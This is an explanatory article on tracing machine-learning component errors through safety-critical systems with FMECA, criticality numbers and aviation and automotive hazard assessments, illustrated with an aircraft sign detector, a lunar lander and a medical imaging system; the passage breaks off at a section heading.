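# Tracing the effects and criticality of machine-learning errors through a system

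## How failure analysis traces an error through a system

A machine-learning component is a trained model together with the processing steps and hardware that make it a working part of a larger system. Examples are the pedestrian detector in a car and the sign reader in an aircraft. All such components make errors, such as overlooking an object or reporting one that is not there. Many of these errors do no harm, because the component gets the next camera image right or because nothing was in the way, but others lead to a crash. Whether an error does harm often depends on the rest of the system and the situation at that moment.

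Safety engineers trace an error from the component's output to the behaviour of the whole system, then rate how much the result matters. They can lower the rating by citing a safeguard, such as a second sensor, so the rating's accuracy depends a good deal on whether the safeguard works as claimed.

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is one of the oldest systematic methods for both steps. The analyst works from the bottom up, taking one part, listing the ways it can fail, working out how each failure affects everything above it, and ranking the failures. Engineers developed FMECA for valves, relays and transistors, and it suits neural networks less well.

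### The worksheet

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, a guidance page for defence engineers, the method began with a US military procedure dated 9 November 1949 and reached the aerospace industry and the Apollo programme in the 1960s. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a US defence information centre, credits NASA with inventing it, but the 1949 procedure is older than NASA. The classic version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, which replaced separate standards for ships and aircraft. Standards.ie's *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980), a catalogue entry, lists the standard as withdrawn on 4 August 1998, though military and space engineers have continued to use the method.

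The analyst fills in a worksheet with one row for each failure mode, or way a part can fail. The row begins with the part, its function, the failure mode and the likely causes. Another column gives the phase of the mission, and this is the main place where the analyst records the situation in which the failure happens. *Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis*, a Norwegian teaching text, lists taxi, take-off, climb and cruise among the phases for an aeroplane.

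Then come the effects, at three levels:

- The local effect is what the failure does to the part itself.
- The next-higher effect is what it does to the assembly that uses the part's output.
- The end effect is what it does to the whole system.

In the teaching text's example, a bicycle chain fails from fatigue, so the gear gets no torque, the bicycle does not move, and the rider misses a lecture.

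The remaining columns cover how an operator would notice the failure, what "compensating provisions" exist, and how severe the end effect is. Compensating provisions include redundant parts, monitoring and alarm devices, backup modes and actions by the operator. For severity the Department of Defense uses four categories:

- Category I, catastrophic: death, or loss of the aircraft, ship or other weapon system.
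- Category II, critical: severe injury, or major damage that ends the mission.
- Category III, marginal: minor injury or damage, with delay or a degraded mission.
- Category IV, minor: no injury or damage, only unscheduled maintenance or repair.

Severity in this scheme means the worst potential consequence, however improbable. Standards differ on whether a higher class number means greater severity, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that class 5 is the worst in the British standard BS 5760.

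### Putting a number on criticality

Severity alone makes a poor guide to priorities, since almost any part of an aircraft can contribute to a fatal accident if enough else goes wrong. Criticality combines the severity of a failure mode with its probability of producing that effect. In the quantitative version the analyst calculates, for each failure mode and severity category:

**C = β · α · λ · t**

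- λ is the failure rate of the part, usually in failures per million hours.
- α is the fraction of those failures that take the form in question. In a transistor example from the Reliability Analysis Center, 57% of failures are excessive leakage, 34% a low breakdown voltage and 9% an open circuit.
- t is the length of the mission phase, in hours or operating cycles.
- β is the conditional effect probability: the probability that the stated effect follows, given that the failure mode has occurred.

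The product is how many times the analyst expects this failure mode to produce this effect during the phase. The criticality number of a part is the sum of the products for all its failure modes within one severity category.

The Reliability Analysis Center's guide illustrates β with a train's brakes. The brakes have a failure rate of 0.01 per million hours, half of their failures lock the wheels, and the journey takes 20 hours. The expected number of lock-ups is 0.5 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ × 20, or one in ten million journeys. Usually the train skids to a stop, and the guide gives this outcome a β of 0.9. Occasionally, depending on where and when the brakes lock, the train derails, and β is 0.1. So the criticality is 9 × 10⁻⁸ for the skid and 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the derailment. The guide then adds the two, which seems a mistake for safety purposes because a derailment is much more severe than a skid. The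 military procedure adds criticalities only within a severity category.

Even for hardware, β is the weakest number in the formula. The Department of Defense says it "represents the analyst's judgment", and its table of guide values gives 1 for an actual loss, 0.1 to 1 for a probable loss, up to 0.1 for a possible loss and 0 for no effect. The Reliability Analysis Center found two conflicting readings of β. In the first, β is the share of cases in which the failure mode leads to a particular effect, so the values for all the mode's possible effects add up to one. In the second, which the table suggests, β is the probability of losing the system, so it acts as a second severity score. The centre prefers the first reading, and the train example follows it. Because of this reliance on judgement, the military procedure's appendix warns that criticality numbers should serve only as indicators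 of relative priority.

Many engineers use a different score, the risk priority number. In the generic procedure in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), the analyst scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the failure mode and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiplies the three scores. With the usual scales from 1 to 10, the maximum is 1,000. The scores are quick to assign, but the product can hide a severe effect. A failure mode with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, the same as one with scores of 3, 5 and 4, even though the first has a much more severe effect and may kill someone. In FMECA, severity is a separate category, and the analyst plots criticality against it. The risk priority number also does not include β as a separate factor. An analyst who knows that a failure is harmless at walking pace has to reflect that in one of the three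 scores, where a later reader will not see it.

### Errors in which nothing breaks

The λ in the formula comes from handbooks and field records of parts that broke. Engineers call these failures random because nobody can predict when wear, heat or a flaw in the material will destroy a part. Two identical relays will fail at different times, but a large batch has a fairly steady failure rate.

A systematic failure originates in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Ordinary software bugs are systematic failures. The Department of Defense excluded software from its procedure, and aviation handles software errors mainly by requiring rigorous development. Aviation analysts also leave software errors out of the fault tree by convention. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down, through "and" and "or" gates, to the combinations of causes that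 would produce it.

Machine-learning errors are systematic too. Pai (2025) explains why in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A trained network that no longer learns in use is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output, right or wrong. If it misses a sign in an image, it will miss the sign every time it processes that image. No part has broken, so replacing the hardware changes nothing, and an identical spare given the same image would make the same mistake.

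There is a difference from the ordinary bug, though. A programmer who finds a bug can usually remove it, whereas developers of a network expect it to get some share of new inputs wrong and can seldom list them in advance. What they can do is estimate how often such inputs turn up. Pai defines the failure probability of a model this way:

**P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)**

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. Pr(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The network determines only 1(x), and all the randomness comes from Pr(x), which depends on the environment outside the network.

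Suppose a network misses every sign that has a low sun behind it and no others. Its error probability is 2% at an airport where 2% of encounters with signs are like that, and 10% at an airport where 10% are, even though the network and computer are the same. A hardware failure rate λ from a handbook would carry over from one airport to the other, with corrections for conditions such as temperature, but this error probability does not. It holds only for the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, and only while the mix of inputs in that domain stays the same. It is also better expressed per encounter or per flight than per hour, since an aircraft at the gate meets no signs. Whether such a figure may be used alongside hardware failure rates in a safety calculation is disputed. Pai thinks it may, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

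Some harmful outcomes fit even less well, because no single component appears to have failed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the work goes wrong. A worksheet with rows only for components would probably miss this case. Pan and colleagues keep the method but extend it to failures at the interfaces between components. They also hold that a reliability claim means little until the engineers have defined what counts as a failure and under what conditions the claim holds. Hardware analysts could often take the definition of failure for granted, because a broken relay is easy to recognize. With a sign detector, somebody has to decide whether a failure is one missed image, ten in a row, or only a missing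 warning.

### A missed "no entry" sign

A small aircraft system shows how the tracing works. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assesses the system, and Pai adapted the design a year later. The system is meant to keep a taxiing aircraft out of areas marked with "no entry" signs, such as a road that crosses the airfield or a taxiway that the aircraft would enter in the wrong direction.

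A forward-facing camera on the aircraft records video, which pre-processing turns into a series of images. A deep neural network decides whether each image contains a "no entry" sign. Post-processing collects twelve successive answers and confirms a sign if enough of them are detections, in any order. The confirmation goes to a controller, which has the flight warning system alert the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai sets that function aside and treats the system as an aid to the pilot. The system is designed for taxiing at up to 30 knots (about 15 metres per second) and for detecting signs up to 85 metres away.

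Pilots remain the main protection. They watch for signs while taxiing and slow down near restricted areas, so the alert matters mostly when they are distracted.

Pai corrects an error in the earlier assessment that is relevant to every analysis of this kind. The 2024 fault tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. But an alert can also fail to appear when the camera, controller and warning system are all working, because the network did not recognise the sign. A self-test for dead equipment would not detect this failure.

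Now take a missed sign and follow it upwards. The outcome depends on how long the error lasts and on what the pilot is doing:

| Level | One image missed | Most of the twelve missed, pilot looking out | Most of the twelve missed, pilot distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local effect: the network | "No sign" for one image | "No sign" for most images | "No sign" for most images |
| Next-higher effect: post-processing and controller | Sign confirmed, alert given | No confirmation, no alert | No confirmation, no alert |
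| End effect: aircraft and crew | None | Pilot sees the sign and stops | Aircraft enters the restricted area |

In the last two columns, the network, the post-processing and the controller do the same things, and only the pilot's attention differs. Even if the aircraft enters the restricted area, the area may be empty, in which case the crew has to write a report but nobody is hurt.

All of this belongs in β, the probability that harm follows once an error has happened. The error rate measures only how often the network misses the sign. Post-processing lowers β because it tolerates isolated misses. A watchful pilot lowers it further, and heavy traffic beyond the sign raises it. For most other machine-learning errors, context and architecture also act mainly through β.

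The condition "once the error has happened" is easy to neglect when setting β. Suppose that pilots overlook one sign in a hundred overall, but that the network's misses all happen in fog, where pilots overlook half the signs. The right β is then 0.5, and the danger is fifty times as great as it would appear with β set at 0.01. Fog would be a common cause of failure in two protections that look separate on the block diagram.

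Analysts have some freedom in where they count these influences, and two careful worksheets may differ for that reason alone. Pai counts post-processing as part of the machine-learning component, so the failure mode is an unconfirmed sign, and an isolated missed image is internal to the component. The 2024 assessment counted post-processing as part of the controller. This choice determines whether the benefit of post-processing appears in the error rate or in β. The pilot's lookout can similarly affect either the severity class or β. Both studies rate a failed alert as only "minor", one of aviation's severity classes, and Pai notes that the pilot's role influenced this rating. An analyst who accepts the milder class because of the pilot's role and then lowers β for the same reason has counted the pilot twice.

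The development assurance level that a network needs can depend on how its output is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) considers three uses for a system that recognises airport signs. If the system only displays signs to the pilot, it needs level D, the lowest level considered. If it triggers a cockpit warning or automatic braking, it needs level C, and if it steers a fully autonomous aircraft, it needs level B or A. A missed sign is the same error in all three uses, but as the system takes on more control, fewer people and devices can catch the error before it affects the aircraft.

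For the middle use, they added a monitor, a function that checks a component's inputs, outputs or effects and can reject them. Their monitor compares the answers of two differently built networks and blocks the output when they disagree too much. Some systems respond to a blocked output with a fallback function, a simpler function that takes over when the main one is rejected or lost. Monitors and fallbacks both count as compensating provisions in a FMECA worksheet, but listing them there does not establish how often they work.

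FMECA also handles combinations of failures poorly. The Department of Defense tells analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system, with exceptions for undetectable failures and for safety devices. The alerting system is a safety device, and a sign it misses leads to damage only if the pilot misses the sign too. But a distracted pilot is not a component, and the UK Ministry of Defence notes that human and external influences contribute to most accidents and yet do not usually appear among the failure modes. To estimate the probability that both the system and the pilot miss the sign, engineers need a model of how the two failures combine, typically a fault tree.

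## Worksheet analyses of machine-learning components

Before engineers draw that fault tree, they need to know which errors belong in it and how each one could lead to an accident. They usually work this out by filling in a FMECA worksheet. For a machine-learning (ML) component, the analyst defines the output and lists the ways it can deviate from the required one. For each deviation, the analyst asks what the consumer of the output (which may be a controller, a route planner or a person) does with it, follows the consequences to the end effect, and rates the row.

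Most published worksheets of this kind are demonstrations in which a method's inventors fill in a few rows for a simplified system. The entries are expert judgement, so they are better evidence of how an error could pass through a system than of how often it does.

### Listing the deviations

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) offers a ready-made list of failure modes. ECSS is the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards. The handbook treats an ML model as a black box and as the smallest unit of software in the analysis, so analysts can start before anyone has trained the model. They take each module through two groups of failure modes:

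- Function failures: the module does not perform its function, performs it wrongly, or performs it at the wrong time.
- Input and output failures: too much or too little data, an incorrect value, a value outside the specified range, or the wrong data type, such as a 32-bit number where the next module expects 16 bits.

A sample sheet applies the list to a module that calculates a pressure but leaves the columns for causes and effects blank. Most of the input and output failures are familiar from ordinary software, and a simple range check would catch several of them. The typical ML error is a plausible but wrong value, which the list covers only with "performed wrongly" and "incorrect value". Those entries are too broad to trace. A pressure estimate that is too high may open a relief valve unnecessarily, while one that is too low may lead to a burst tank, so the analyst has to give each error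 its own row.

Some worksheet analyses use guide words, which come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which a team combines words such as "no", "more" and "early" with each property of a process. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) adapted the method for a driverless vehicle that follows a lead vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway to protect road workers. Their words for perception are "no", "nonexistent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". Combining these with the position, size and speed of nearby objects gives worksheet rows for an object that the vehicle misses, one that it detects but is not there, and one that seems slower than it is. Planning and action have their own words, such as "physically not possible" for a turn that the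 vehicle could not make.

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) filled in a similar worksheet for an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object-detection network. In one row, the images stop arriving for a moment, the vehicle takes no action, and the current pushes it off course. The proposed mitigations include an acoustic guidance system, a route mapped in advance, and a rule to keep as far away as possible when uncertain. The other rows the paper prints for the whole vehicle also concern lost or corrupted data and failed hardware. Misclassification appears only as a cause. To find remedies for it, Qi and colleagues analyse the model's development at a lower level of the hierarchy, where the deviations include too little data and wrong labels.

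*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, covers only the development process. The rows of its worksheet follow the eleven steps of building a model, starting with data requests and data collection. Such a worksheet may explain why a detector misses pedestrians in the rain, and removing the cause would lower the error rate. But it does not trace how a miss leads to a collision, so it does not help estimate β, the probability that harm follows from the error.

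ECSS's list should also have an entry for how long an error lasts. Without one, a single missed image and a run of missed images would share a row, although the airport sign detector tolerates only a single miss. Reliability engineers have long distinguished intermittent failures from lasting ones and sudden failures from gradual ones, as *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* recounts.

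### From the wrong output to the end effect

The handbook's worked example is a lunar lander. An ML application estimates the distance to the Moon's surface, and the lander fires its engines when the estimate is small enough. If the estimate is too large, the engines fire late and the lander crashes. If it is too small, they fire early, and the descent takes longer and uses more fuel. ECSS rates the late burn as probably "critical", the category for loss of the mission, and the early burn as much less serious.

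Treating the early burn as less severe assumes, as the handbook mentions, that the lander has spare fuel and time to correct itself. Without the spare fuel, it runs out above the surface and crashes anyway. Severity in FMECA means the worst potential consequence, so the early burn should get the same rating as the late one unless the designers guarantee that margin of fuel and time.

A classifier with n classes can make n(n − 1) different errors, because it can mistake each class for any of the others, whereas a distance estimate can only be too high or too low. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting (2025)* sets a severity level for every such pair of classes in two collections of traffic-sign images. One of these, a German benchmark, has 43 classes and so 1,806 possible confusions. The direction of the error matters here, as it does for distance.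 A car that mistakes a stop sign for a priority-road sign drives into the junction, while the opposite mistake makes it stop for no reason.

The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, a table of test results in which the entry C_ij counts how many signs of class i the classifier took for class j. The chance that it makes this mistake, given a sign of class i, is:

**P_ij = C_ij / Σ_k C_ik**

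Counted occurrence scores are better than guessed ones because anyone can repeat the count. However, they apply to real roads only if signs appear there in much the same conditions as in the test images. Giving each pair a single severity level also leaves out the situation, although missing a stop sign is far worse when a lorry is coming.

Classification failure mode and effects analysis, which Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published in 2019, brings in the consumer of the output. Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, outlines how it works for a self-driving car:

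1. The analysts arrange the classes in a hierarchy. Pedestrians and cyclists, for example, both come under "vulnerable road user". A classifier that cannot tell which of the two it has in view can report the broader class.
2. They list the classification cases systematically. A pedestrian may come out as a pedestrian, as either a pedestrian or a cyclist, as a cyclist, as part of the road, or as anything at all. Background objects get the same treatment, such as a mannequin that the classifier takes for a pedestrian.
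3. They write down the driving policy, meaning what the car does in response to each reported class.
4. For each case they compare the car's behaviour with what the policy requires for the true class, and judge the deviation by the added risk and by the lost progress.
5. They enter these judgements in a table laid out like the confusion matrix.

Mistaking a mannequin for a pedestrian mostly causes delay, because the car waits for something that will never cross, whereas mistaking a pedestrian for road surface may be fatal. If the driving policy gives cyclists and pedestrians the same clearance and right of way, confusing them has no effect. Changing the policy can therefore change the severity of a network's errors even if the network stays the same.

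The benefit of the broader classes is less certain. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving (2023)* builds a class hierarchy from legal, safety and perception requirements and concludes that the distance between two classes reflects the severity of confusing them only to a limited degree. Most confusions between legal categories lead directly to breaking a traffic rule. The paper found four candidate cases in which a system in doubt could safely assume a neighbouring legal category. Two of them fail because a car that is wrong about being on a motorway or in a built-up area badly misjudges the speed limit. "Vulnerable road user" works as a broader class because the same cautious behaviour suits everyone in it, but few legal categories have that property.

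Whether an error has any effect also depends on the situation. *MTBF Model for AVs (2022)* counts a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the safety decision of the vehicle's planning module. A phantom object in the next lane, outside the car's path, may change nothing. Safety-relevant errors either overstate the risk, so that the car brakes unnecessarily, or understate it, so that the car brakes too little. The severity of a resulting collision depends largely on its speed. Similarly, *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes failing to detect a vehicle as hazardous when the vehicle is close but benign when it is far away.

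All this is hard to fit into a worksheet whose only column for the situation is the mission phase. Bagschik and colleagues replaced that column with a description of the scene, including the road layout, weather, traffic, any object on the hard shoulder, and whether their vehicle is standing still or driving at 10 or 80 km/h. They used a database to generate every combination of scene and malfunction and drop those that made no sense, such as a failure to consider a relevant object in a scene without objects.

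They deliberately kept the descriptions coarse. Weather, for instance, was either within the system's limits or outside them. In the automotive method, a rating depends partly on exposure, or how common the situation is, and Bagschik and colleagues warn that very detailed scenes are rarer and so receive lower ratings. Suppose a fault is dangerous on wet roads, where 10% of driving takes place. An analyst who splits this driving into ten scenes of 1% each will give every scene a lower exposure rating, so the worksheet will understate the danger even though it looks more thorough.

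### One row in numbers

Suppose, in the taxiing aircraft example, that the system fails to give an alert for a "no entry" sign once in 10,000 flights (an invented figure). This probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight replaces α · λ · t in the criticality formula. The end effect is that the aircraft enters the restricted area, which happens only if the crew also misses the sign, so β is the probability that the crew misses the sign on flights when the alert has failed.

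A probability scale for the last column comes from ECSS's (2009) general FMECA standard for space projects. Customers may adapt this example scale, which labels probabilities up to 10⁻⁵ per mission "extremely remote" and those from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ "remote".

| Assumption | β | Entries into the area per flight | Probability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for the crew | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | Remote |
| Crew misses 1 sign in 100 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | Extremely remote |
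| Fog, crew misses 3 signs in 10 | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Remote |

The severity is the same in all three rows because the aircraft ends up in the same place. Only the probability changes. With a watchful crew in clear weather, the row drops one level. If the missed alerts happen in fog, it returns to the level it would have had without crew credit.

In practice, a share f of the missed alerts would happen in fog and the rest in clear air, so β = 0.3f + 0.01(1 − f). The row returns to "remote" once β exceeds 0.1, which happens when f passes about 31%. An analyst who wants to claim the lower level therefore has to know f, and most worksheets have no column for it.

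### Rating before or after the safeguards

Keeping severity fixed in that example follows a rule. ECSS's 2009 standard tells analysts to assign the severity category without considering any compensating provisions. They record redundancy in a suffix. A rating of 3SP means that a single failure can produce category 3 consequences, and 3R means that the same consequences follow only after all the redundant items have failed. Redundancy lowers the probability number but not the severity number. (The standard numbers severity in both directions. Catastrophic is severity level 1, and it scores 4 in the criticality calculation.)

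This lets a later reader see what would happen if the safeguard failed. The rule also affects which items need special attention. Under the standard, an item is critical if a single-point failure has catastrophic, critical or major consequences. Redundancy can therefore take an item off the list of critical items, unless the consequences would be catastrophic, however many spares there are.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a hazard analysis at the start of a project. The analysis sets an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers must develop a function. Bagschik and colleagues quote its rule that safety mechanisms that the developers intend to build, or that earlier models already had, "shall not be considered" in this analysis.

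This is because the hazard analysis sets the requirements for those mechanisms. Suppose a car's automatic braking can react to phantom objects, and the designers plan a radar check to reject them. If the analyst counts the check in advance, unwanted braking looks unlikely and gets a low ASIL. The radar check then needs little rigour too, so it can no longer justify the low rating. Under ISO 26262, the analyst rates unwanted braking as though the check did not exist, and the resulting ASIL determines how rigorously the engineers must build whatever prevents it.

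The original rating excludes the vehicle's own safety mechanisms but counts exposure and the driver's ability to avert harm. The safety mechanisms are credited later, once there is a safety concept to assess. Bagschik and colleagues suggest using an event tree for that step, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Aviation hazard tables divide these factors differently. In the earlier example of a missed sign alert, the pilot's role influenced the severity.

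The order of entries on a worksheet can make these rules harder to follow. SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British manual on reliability and maintainability, lists compensating provisions after failure effects and before severity. An analyst who fills in the entries in order must therefore rate severity as if there were no safeguards just after writing them down. Unless the ground rules are explicit, some analysts will rate severity with the safeguards and others without them, and readers will not be able to tell from the worksheet which they did.

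Space software has a rule that gives credit for safeguards, and ECSS's handbook extends it to ML. Each piece of software gets a criticality category from A, the strictest, to D. Software in a function whose failure would be catastrophic is category A if nothing compensates for that failure. It drops to B if there is a suitable compensating provision, which may be hardware, other software or an operational procedure. If the provision is software, that software becomes category A. The strictest requirements then apply to the safeguard instead of the ML model, and the safeguard is normally much easier to verify.

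Because the handbook does not cover category A, a developer who follows it can use ML in a function with catastrophic failure effects only by putting an adequate safeguard around the model. The safeguard should also work differently from the model. To avoid common-cause failures, ECSS recommends against using one ML model to compensate for another ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML"). In its lander example, however, ECSS allows a second ML algorithm but prefers a classical one, which is less precise but more predictable.

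The rule's weakness is that the credit is always one category. An operational procedure that people follow most of the time lowers the category by the same amount as a hardware limit that almost never fails, provided that both satisfy the conditions in ECSS's other standards. The category therefore indicates that a safeguard exists and has met those conditions, but does not measure β.

### A medical example with an "and" gate

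In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) analyse an imaginary clinic where an ML system marks possible tumours on body scans of cancer patients, and physicians use the marked scans to decide on treatment. They first give each failure a risk priority number without accounting for any checks the clinic already has.

The highest score in their two tables, 240, is for a faulty prediction by a model that is not robust, meaning that small changes in the input can cause it to predict wrongly. The score is the product of occurrence (3), severity (8) and lack of detectability (10). A hardware failure in the same ML system scores only 5 (1 × 5 × 1).

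Mercolli and colleagues then draw a fault tree, in which an "and" gate joins the two events required for a wrong prescription to stem from the ML system: a faulty output and the physicians' failure to recognise it. They argue from this that a second pass could lower the detectability score if the clinic's checks stop faulty outputs from going further, but they give no new value. With a score of 2, which their table assigns to several errors by physicians, the product would fall from 240 to 48.

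The gate alone cannot justify that reduction. An analyst would draw the same gate for physicians who catch 99% of faulty outputs and for physicians who catch 10%. The size of the reduction depends on the probability that the physicians overlook an error the ML system has made, which the diagram does not show. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, a score of 10 means that more than 20% of failures go undetected, and a score of 1 means that fewer than one in 10,000 do. Someone would have to find out where the physicians fall on this scale.

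The second table is a reason for caution about lowering the detectability score in the ML row. It has a row for physicians who misinterpret the data because of a faulty ML output, with an occurrence of 6, the highest in either table, a severity of 10 and a product of 120. The 6 is difficult to understand as a plain frequency, since faulty predictions score no more than 3 and physicians cannot be misled by an error that has not happened. It makes more sense as a measure of how often a faulty output, once it occurs, misleads the physicians. On that reading, the analysts expect the physicians' check to fail fairly often. Lowering the ML row's detectability score while leaving the physicians' row unchanged would count that check as an effective barrier, although the same analysis treats it as weak.

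Mercolli and colleagues expect ML to speed up the search for tumours considerably. But a physician who saves time by relying on the system's marks no longer reads the whole scan independently, and this quicker reading is likely to miss a tumour that the system failed to mark.

They advise against relying on a single barrier and propose that clinics regularly test the ML system on difficult and corrupted images. Those tests would improve the estimate of how often the model fails, but the detectability score depends on how well physicians catch its errors. To support a lower score, a clinic could give its physicians scans with known ML errors and count how many of the errors they catch under normal time pressure.

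Mercolli and colleagues also suggest that an interpretable model, whose reasoning people can follow, could lower the severity score as well as the occurrence score. This conflicts with the rule on severity. An explanation might help a physician notice a tumour that the model missed, which would be a reason to lower the detectability score. But it would not reduce the harm to the patient if nobody noticed the tumour.

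They give the scores only as illustrations and tell readers not to use them in a real analysis. The method is sound up to the gate and correctly identifies the physicians' review as the place where the clinic can stop an ML error. The reduction from 240 still needs to be measured.

### Single points of failure

Worksheets are most useful for finding failure paths. The Department of Defense defines a single failure point as an item whose failure would make the system fail and for which no redundancy or alternative procedure compensates. An analyst can often find one without any numbers. In the lunar lander, a classical algorithm runs alongside the ML model. If both get their data from the same laser rangefinder, a fault in that instrument can mislead both, so the algorithm is not a fully independent second channel. The ECSS standard warns about the hardware equivalent, two redundant paths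 that share one integrated circuit.

The standard also shows how to trace a failure across company boundaries. An end effect in a supplier's sheet becomes a failure mode in the customer's sheet one level up, and the supplier's failure mode becomes its cause. For example, "no confirmation of a sign" is an end effect for the maker of a sign detector but a failure mode for the aircraft manufacturer, where its effects depend on the controller and the crew.

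A worksheet analysis misses any error path through a component that has no row in the worksheet. In the car industry, engineers label a component "quality management" when ordinary good practice is enough and no ASIL applies. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) observe that safety analyses have traditionally left out such components. They argue that once a system includes AI, these components can contribute to hazards that arise without any fault. Leaving them out assumes that engineers can tell in advance which components are harmless, but with ML the analysis is partly meant to find that out.

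### Combinations, timing and agreement between analysts

The error rate in a row has to come from outside the worksheet, such as from test results or field data. The probability that two protections fail together must also come from outside, because ECSS's standard, like the military procedure, treats each failure as the only one. Bagschik and colleagues likewise had their database remove every combination of two or more failures. For the probability that all redundant items fail, the ECSS standard refers analysts to a separate reliability analysis. The value of 0.3 for a crew in fog therefore could not have come from the worksheet.

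A worksheet can at least warn of timing problems. ECSS requires analysts to flag any failure for which detection and recovery take longer than the time until the consequences become irreversible. If a lander needs three seconds to reject a bad distance estimate and start the backup, but a crash becomes unavoidable after two seconds, the backup does not count as protection. The comparison fits in one cell, but both times have to come from calculations or tests. For an ML component, the detection and recovery time depends on how many wrong outputs arrive in a row, which the worksheet entry "performed wrongly" does not specify.

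There is little evidence on how far analysts agree when they rate ML components. Mercolli and colleagues warn that the scores are subjective and can vary widely, and recommend that people from several professions assign them together. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about using failure mode and effects analysis and a second safety method for the social and ethical risks of ML. They concluded that both methods could usefully structure this work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Neither study compared separate teams' ratings of the same component.

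Rismani and colleagues describe a detection score that rises as detection becomes more likely, then multiply it into a number that is supposed to rise with risk. Taken literally, this would rank the failures that are easiest to detect as the highest risks. Mercolli and colleagues avoid the problem by giving higher scores to failures that are harder to detect.

Small disagreements also grow when analysts multiply their scores. Suppose a second team differs from Mercolli and colleagues by no more than one point on each score. Its result for the non-robust model could range from 2 × 7 × 9 = 126 to 4 × 9 × 10 = 360. Its result for a human error in interpreting the scan, which the first team rates at 3 × 10 × 4 = 120, could range from 54 to 200. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about which of these problems the clinic should tackle first.

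## Hazard assessments and assurance levels in aviation

In aviation, individual teams have less discretion in rating failures. Engineers start with the aircraft's functions rather than its parts, consider what would happen if each function failed, and grade the severity of the effects on an industry-wide scale. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously engineers must develop anything that could cause it. They then use the worksheet to identify the errors that could lead to each failure.

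The severity grade still depends on judgement. In the published assessments of ML systems, the same error can be graded minor or catastrophic, and much of the difference comes from what the analysts expect the pilot to do.

### From functions to requirements

Two guides set out the process: ARP4754B for developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A for the safety analyses that go with development. SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, publish them jointly. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis from a project with the helicopter division of the manufacturer Leonardo, describes the main steps:

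1. Functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems. For each function they list the failure conditions, meaning the states of the aircraft that failures can cause. They describe the effects on the aircraft, crew and passengers, usually in the flight phase and conditions where the failure would do most harm, and choose a severity class.
2. Preliminary system safety assessment. They take a proposed design, check whether it could meet the objectives that follow from the severity classes, and turn those objectives into requirements for each item, including any ML component.
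3. System safety assessment. Once the system exists, they verify that it meets the requirements, using test results, fault trees and worksheets.

The aircraft as a whole goes through the same steps, and engineers repeat them when the design changes.

A function can fail by loss, where it stops, or by malfunction, where it continues with a wrong output. Aviation engineers call that output misleading if nothing warns the crew. Dalla Corte adds a variant for ML, the frozen output, in which the model keeps returning the same value. Most ML errors are malfunctions. With a detector, however, loss and malfunction are harder to tell apart, because a missed aircraft and a failed camera look the same from the cockpit unless something alerts the crew to the fault.

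The certification rules for large helicopters, issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), attach a probability to each severity class, and ARP4754B attaches a development assurance level:

| Severity | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour must be below | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, excessive workload, a few deaths or severe injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
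| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, significant extra workload, non-fatal injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The probability objective applies only to random hardware failures. For software, engineers rely on rigorous development, and the assurance level determines how rigorous it must be. At level A, for example, people who did not write the software must verify it.

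An ML component's errors are systematic, but developers can estimate their rate. According to Dalla Corte, EASA's guidance calls for both kinds of evidence for such a component. The component gets an assurance level, and where the safety assessment needs a number, the developer has to derive a conservative estimate of each failure mode's probability from the model's measured performance.

### Lower levels for independent parts

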